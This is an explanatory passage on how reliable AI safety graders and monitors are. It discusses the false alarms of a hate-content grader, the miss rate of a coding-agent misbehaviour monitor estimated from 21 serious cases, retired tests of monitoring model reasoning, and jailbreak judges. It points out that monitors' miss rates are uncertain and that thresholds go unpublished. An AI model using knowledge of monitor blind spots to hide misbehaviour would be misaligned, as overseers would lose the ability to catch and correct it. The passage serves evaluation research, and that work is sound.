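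In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the score on hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text. Its rules allow such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable responses as violations. OpenAI found these false alarms because it investigated an unexpected result. If the grader had missed real violations instead, the score would have been higher and attracted less attention.

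The same card gives error rates for the monitor of coding agents. The monitor caught serious cases 97.6% of the time, based on 21 real transcripts that it rated ten times each. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave the serious rating 69% of the time. Repeating the ratings shows how consistent the monitor is, but it doesn't add to the 21 independent serious cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21, its true miss rate could have been 13%.

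Grading problems also led OpenAI to stop using two of its tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. One had a mismatch between the monitor and the answer grader, and the other needed more reliable grading. The card doesn't give an error rate that would have been acceptable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment evaluations for its next major model that can block internal use. OpenAI uses these to decide whether people may use the trained model, not whether a judge may be used to train it. The card also warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in older cards, because the company's rules, graders and datasets change.

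MLCommons set a target for its panel of jailbreak judges, but the panel it adopted fell short. No laboratory appears to have published the highest miss rate or false-alarm rate it would accept when using a judge's verdicts as a reward. Laboratories may have such limits internally, but outsiders can't check whether a judge met them.
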